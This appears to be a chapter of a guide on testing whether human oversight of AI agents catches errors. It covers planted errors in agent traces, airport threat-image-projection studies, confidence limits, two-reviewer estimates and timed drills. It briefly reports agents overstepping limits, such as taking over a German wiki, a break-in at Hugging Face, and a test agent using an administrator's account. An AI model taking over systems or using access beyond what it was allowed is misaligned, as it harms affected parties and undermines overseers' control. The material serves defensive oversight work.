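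The last row is there because a company has reasons to delay telling outsiders. According to Fortune, OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over the German wiki until after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. OpenAI's planned decision rights include coordinating notices to affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company. A fixed time limit would make the notices harder to delay. Someone outside the company may also hold the missing evidence, as Hugging Face did in July.

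## Testing whether the oversight catches errors

A team can document who may stop a system and still miss the problems that would justify stopping it. A dashboard with no alerts looks the same whether nothing is wrong or problems are going undetected. For instance, OpenAI's report lists no alert during the break-in at Hugging Face.

A month without alerts should reassure a manager more when the team usually catches a larger share of faults. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a serious fault arose this month. If the team catches 90% of such faults, a month without alerts lowers the chance of a hidden one to 1.1%. If it catches only 10%, the chance falls to 9.1%. The dashboard doesn't show the team's catch rate, so the team has to measure it some other way.

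A team has to test its own people on the work they do, because published research offers little help. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field. The only directly relevant evidence it cites is a test in which ten expert reviewers accepted deceptive reports on cyber threats as often as authentic ones. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

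### Planting known errors

Airports have tested their staff this way for years. In threat image projection, software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, and records whether the screener reports it. The screener learns immediately whether the threat was artificial. If it was, she must check the image of the bag again with the threat removed.

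A team can plant errors in agents' traces in much the same way. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for testing AI systems' judgement that would also work for people. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and introduces a single known error. For example, she could take a trace in which an agent correctly reported that all 14 missing scans had arrived, and change the server's list to show only 11. She then compares reviewers who read the case as usual with reviewers asked to look for errors. If the second group does much better, the reviewers can recognise the error but don't normally look for it.

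When errors are planted in a shared log, someone outside the review team should keep a list of them, exclude them from the dashboard's statistics, and be ready to step in before a reviewer shuts down a real service because of one. Reviewers should then read the original trace without the planted error, because it may contain a real one. Airport screeners recheck a bag for the same reason after spotting a fake threat in its X-ray image.

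### What planting does to detection

Planting errors should help reviewers find real ones, because people miss more of what they rarely see. Suppose one case in 1,000 contains a real error, and the team plants errors in another 2.9% of cases. In the earlier model of a reviewer who tries to make as few mistakes as possible, the share of errors she misses falls from 79% to 37%. She also raises more false alarms, in about 0.4% of harmless cases instead of almost none. The planted errors help only if she can't tell them from real ones.

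The evidence from airports is less clear. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats that software showed to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, in 2.9% of bags. The share that screeners found rose over the period, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images, because the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. The study also had no comparison group of screeners who worked without planted threats.

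Researchers found that baggage screeners who scored higher on planted threats were also better at finding real prohibited items. In 1,184 covert tests, auditors tried to get such items through the checkpoint in their baggage, and screeners found 79% of them. Screeners whose score on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. However, screeners found a larger share of the planted threats than of the real items. A team can therefore use planted errors to compare reviewers or follow changes over time, but a score of 90% on planted errors doesn't mean that reviewers catch 90% of real ones.

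Some planted threats are easy to find because they look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in a tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 X-ray images. About one image in six looked artificial, although Buser and colleagues cite the same earlier survey for one in three. Threats that were badly aligned with the other items were easier to find, but the overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without artificial-looking images, the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. These images were much more common among loose items in a tray (45%) than in bags (7%), so choosing the background carefully would remove many of them. An error planted in a trace could look just as odd if, for instance, its timestamp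 doesn't fit the entries around it.

Immediate feedback can mislead people. A screener who reports something and learns that it isn't a planted threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. An overseer could make the same mistake with a real break-in. The message should therefore say that the alarm may be real and needs investigation.

A test with only planted errors also can't measure how often a reviewer objects to sound work. A reviewer who flags every trace would get a perfect score, so the test needs cases verified as harmless too.

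### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose reviewers catch all 60 of the errors that a team plants. If their true miss rate is $q$, the chance of a perfect score is $(1-q)^{60}$. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-q)^{60} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad q \approx \frac{3}{60} = 5\%.$$

If reviewers catch all $n$ planted errors, the upper limit on their true miss rate is about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. With 60 planted errors and no misses, the limit is about 5%. Getting it down to 1% takes about 300 planted errors without a miss. If reviewers miss three of the 60, the limit rises to about 12%.

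The limit applies only to errors like the planted ones. If all 60 are leaked passwords, the result provides no evidence about falsified test results. The limit is also an average for the team, so if six reviewers each caught ten errors, any one of them could still have a miss rate of up to 26%.

Comparing individuals takes even more planted errors. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. If a test has reliability $r$, a test $k$ times as long has reliability

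$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

In the first half-year, 93 planted threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication. By the last half-year it took 189, probably because so many screeners had near-perfect scores that their scores differed little. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when the result has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.9 would have taken between 357 and 728 planted threats per screener.

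The company from the alert example has 57 filtered alerts a day. If it plants errors at the airport's rate, it adds fewer than two a day, so it needs about five weeks to plant 60 and about half a year to give each of three reviewers 100. A ranking of reviewers after one month would therefore mostly reflect chance.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Testing with planted errors shows how well people find the kinds of error the tester thought of. Comparing two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of how many real errors a batch of work contains. Both reviewers read the same cases without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third person removes the false alarms. If one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, the second reviewer caught half of the errors the first one found. Assuming the second reviewer also caught about half of all the errors, the batch contains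 about 30, and both reviewers missed about 5 of them.

The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15 errors, or two thirds. If she finds two thirds of all errors, her 20 are two thirds of the total, which is

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, which leaves about five that neither found. Even under ideal conditions, this estimate has a standard error of about four errors, so the number missed could easily be close to zero or above ten.

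A bigger problem is that two people often overlook the same kind of error. Suppose the batch also contains 20 cases in which an agent used an account it shouldn't have, and neither reviewer knows how to recognise this. The true total is then 50, and the reviewers have missed 25 errors. But their lists don't change, so the estimate is still 30 errors in total, with five missed.

The estimate also goes wrong when some errors are merely harder to catch than others. Two reviewers like those in the earlier example, who catch 95% of easy errors but only 20% of hard ones, would each find 80 errors out of 100, with 73 found by both. The estimate is then 80 × 80 / 73, or about 88. Together they would find 87, so the estimate implies that only one error is left when there are 13.

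In general, if the reviewers catch shares $a$ and $b$ of $N$ errors, and $c$ is the extra share that both catch because they find the same errors easy, the estimate comes out at about

$$N \times \frac{ab}{ab+c}.$$

The estimate is correct when $c$ is zero and too low when $c$ is positive. It can also be too high. If an engineer reads the trace while a security responder reads the network log, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they miss almost none. The calculation would then overestimate how many errors they missed.

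A team can check for this problem by planting errors of different kinds in the batch. If both reviewers miss the same planted errors more often than chance would explain, the team should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Timing the whole chain

Errors planted in a review queue test only the reviewers, not whether the log would have recorded the event, the monitor would have flagged it, or anyone would have stopped the system. To test those steps, a team needs a drill that starts with a real but harmless event. In the hospital, a test agent could use an administrator's account on an isolated copy of the transfer service while an observer notes the time of every step until the agent stops. The results might look like this.

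| Step | Time | Minutes since the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Test agent uses the administrator's account | 02:10 | – |
| Monitor sends an alert | 02:14 | 4 |
| On-call responder opens it | 02:39 | 25 |
| Responder asks the engineer who started the run for permission to stop it | 02:46 | 7 |
| Engineer replies | 03:31 | 45 |
| Responder pauses the run and withdraws the agent's account | 03:34 | 3 |

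The process took 84 minutes, 52 of which were spent deciding. A faster monitor could have saved at most four minutes. The hospital's rules let any overseer pause a run alone, so the responder waited 45 minutes for permission he didn't need. He either didn't know the rule or didn't feel able to use it, and the observer should ask him which.

The observer should also compare who heard about the event with who should have. In this example, nobody told the security team that the responder had withdrawn an account. The table of times doesn't show this omission, because an unsent message has no timestamp.

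Drills are good at revealing faults but don't reliably measure how common they are. If a hospital runs four drills a year and all succeed, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is still just over 50%. Staff who know about a drill beforehand will respond faster than usual. Unannounced drills are more realistic, but after a few of them someone may dismiss a real alert as another test. Everyone should therefore treat an alert as real until a named person confirms that it is a drill, and that person must be reachable throughout.

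### What to ask for

Managers and auditors can learn a lot from four measures, which the team should collect from both tests and real incidents.

| Measure | What to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Time from the event until a person recognised it, and the share of events that nobody recognised | An average covers only the errors that somebody found |
| Time to stop | Time from the event until the harmful activity ended | A clock that starts at the alert leaves out slow detection |
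| Alerts never opened | Number and share, by severity and by shift | Someone can open an alert without reading it |
| Decisions reversed | How often reviewers overrode the system, and how often a later check overturned the reviewers | A low number can mean a good system or a reviewer who approves everything |

If reviewers find five of ten planted errors after ten minutes each and never find the others, the average detection time is ten minutes because it covers only the errors they found. Reporting that they found half within ten minutes and missed the rest is more honest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists attribution error as a useful measurement alongside detection delay. In July, OpenAI's responders detected the compromise of the package server but treated it as a software flaw, so a short detection time would have made their response look better than it was.

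ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends logging every AI decision that a reviewer overrides, with the reasons. It also recommends setting the sample size and acceptable error rate before testing, and giving reviewers a manageable caseload. It suggests, as an option, a "mystery shopping" exercise, in which a tester deliberately gives misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI. This presumably shows whether the reviewer holds to a sound judgement under pressure, which planting errors in a queue can't show.

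The 2025 seminar on oversight had a working group on evaluation. Langer and colleagues report the measures it proposed, which translate easily into questions:

- Has the organisation documented its oversight, what does it cost, and is it succeeding overall?
- Do the overseers know the field, the model and their own task, and are they motivated, efficient and free of overload?
- Does the AI system perform better with oversight than without it?
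- Can people understand the tools that support them, and do those tools detect problems?
- How long do interventions take, and do they follow the agreed procedure?

Whether oversight catches errors is the most important thing to know about it and the hardest to measure. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies label each piece of AI-generated work with the level of oversight it received, and later count the defects at each level. They consider this the most laborious of their oversight measures. Comparing the levels can also mislead, because teams usually review their riskiest work most carefully. Suppose review cuts the defect rate in risky code from 10% to 2%, while unreviewed routine code has a rate of 1%. The reviewed code then has twice the defect rate of the routine code, although review removed four fifths of its defects. A team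 could avoid this problem by fully reviewing a random sample of low-risk work and comparing its defect rate with that of the rest.

### Documenting the arrangement

Testers need to know what is supposed to happen before they can check whether it does. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for writing this down. Its three parts describe the work the AI system does, the people and tools that oversee it, and the steps they follow. The last column below lists a suggested way to check each entry and is not part of the template.

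| Part | Entry | What the team describes | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Task | Goals, risks, measurable outcomes | Compare the risks with past incidents |
| Task | AI system | Functions, inputs, outputs, autonomy, known failures | Plant an example of each known failure |
| Task | People | Skills, discretion, duties, intentions | Ask them to describe their duties |
| Task | Organisation | Reporting lines, rules, resources | Compare the rota with the planned staffing |
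| Oversight | Oversight task | Purpose, goals, outcomes, risks of the oversight itself | Count harmful overrides as well as misses |
| Oversight | Technology | Functions, signals, connections, ways it can fail | Switch off a test monitor and see who notices |
| Oversight | Personnel | Skills, authority, responsibilities, intentions | Have them stop a test run |
| Oversight | Organisation | Teams, procedures, reporting, coordination, constraints | Trace one past concern to its outcome |
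| Process | Monitor | Signals, their interpretation, frequency | Plant errors |
| Process | Assess risk | How overseers judge a risk | Give two overseers the same case |
| Process | Decide | Rules for deciding, and a record of the reasons | Read a sample of the reasons |
| Process | Intervene | Types of action and their timing | Run a timed drill |

A team fills in the first part once and the other two for each layer of oversight (real-time, systemic and compliance), which makes 28 entries. Gaube and colleagues found that good answers needed people who know the daily work, people who know the technology, and people who know governance and ethics. The entry on how the oversight technology can fail is especially useful because it makes the team consider what its dashboard would look like if the data stopped arriving.

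A completed template is only a set of claims. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with experiments on real overseers. Checklists take few resources but may not reveal whether oversight works, while experiments are more informative but need time and expertise. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result.

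Testing only the unclear answers would save effort, but it could miss the worst cases. For example, a hospital can answer a clear yes to "There is a stop button" even if nobody dares to press it at night. Testing a few of the clear answers as well would be safer, starting with those where a wrong answer could do the most harm. Langer, Lazar and Baum also leave open how often to repeat the tests. Planting errors can continue all year with little effort, while a drill makes most sense after a change in the system, the staff on call or the rules about who may stop the system.
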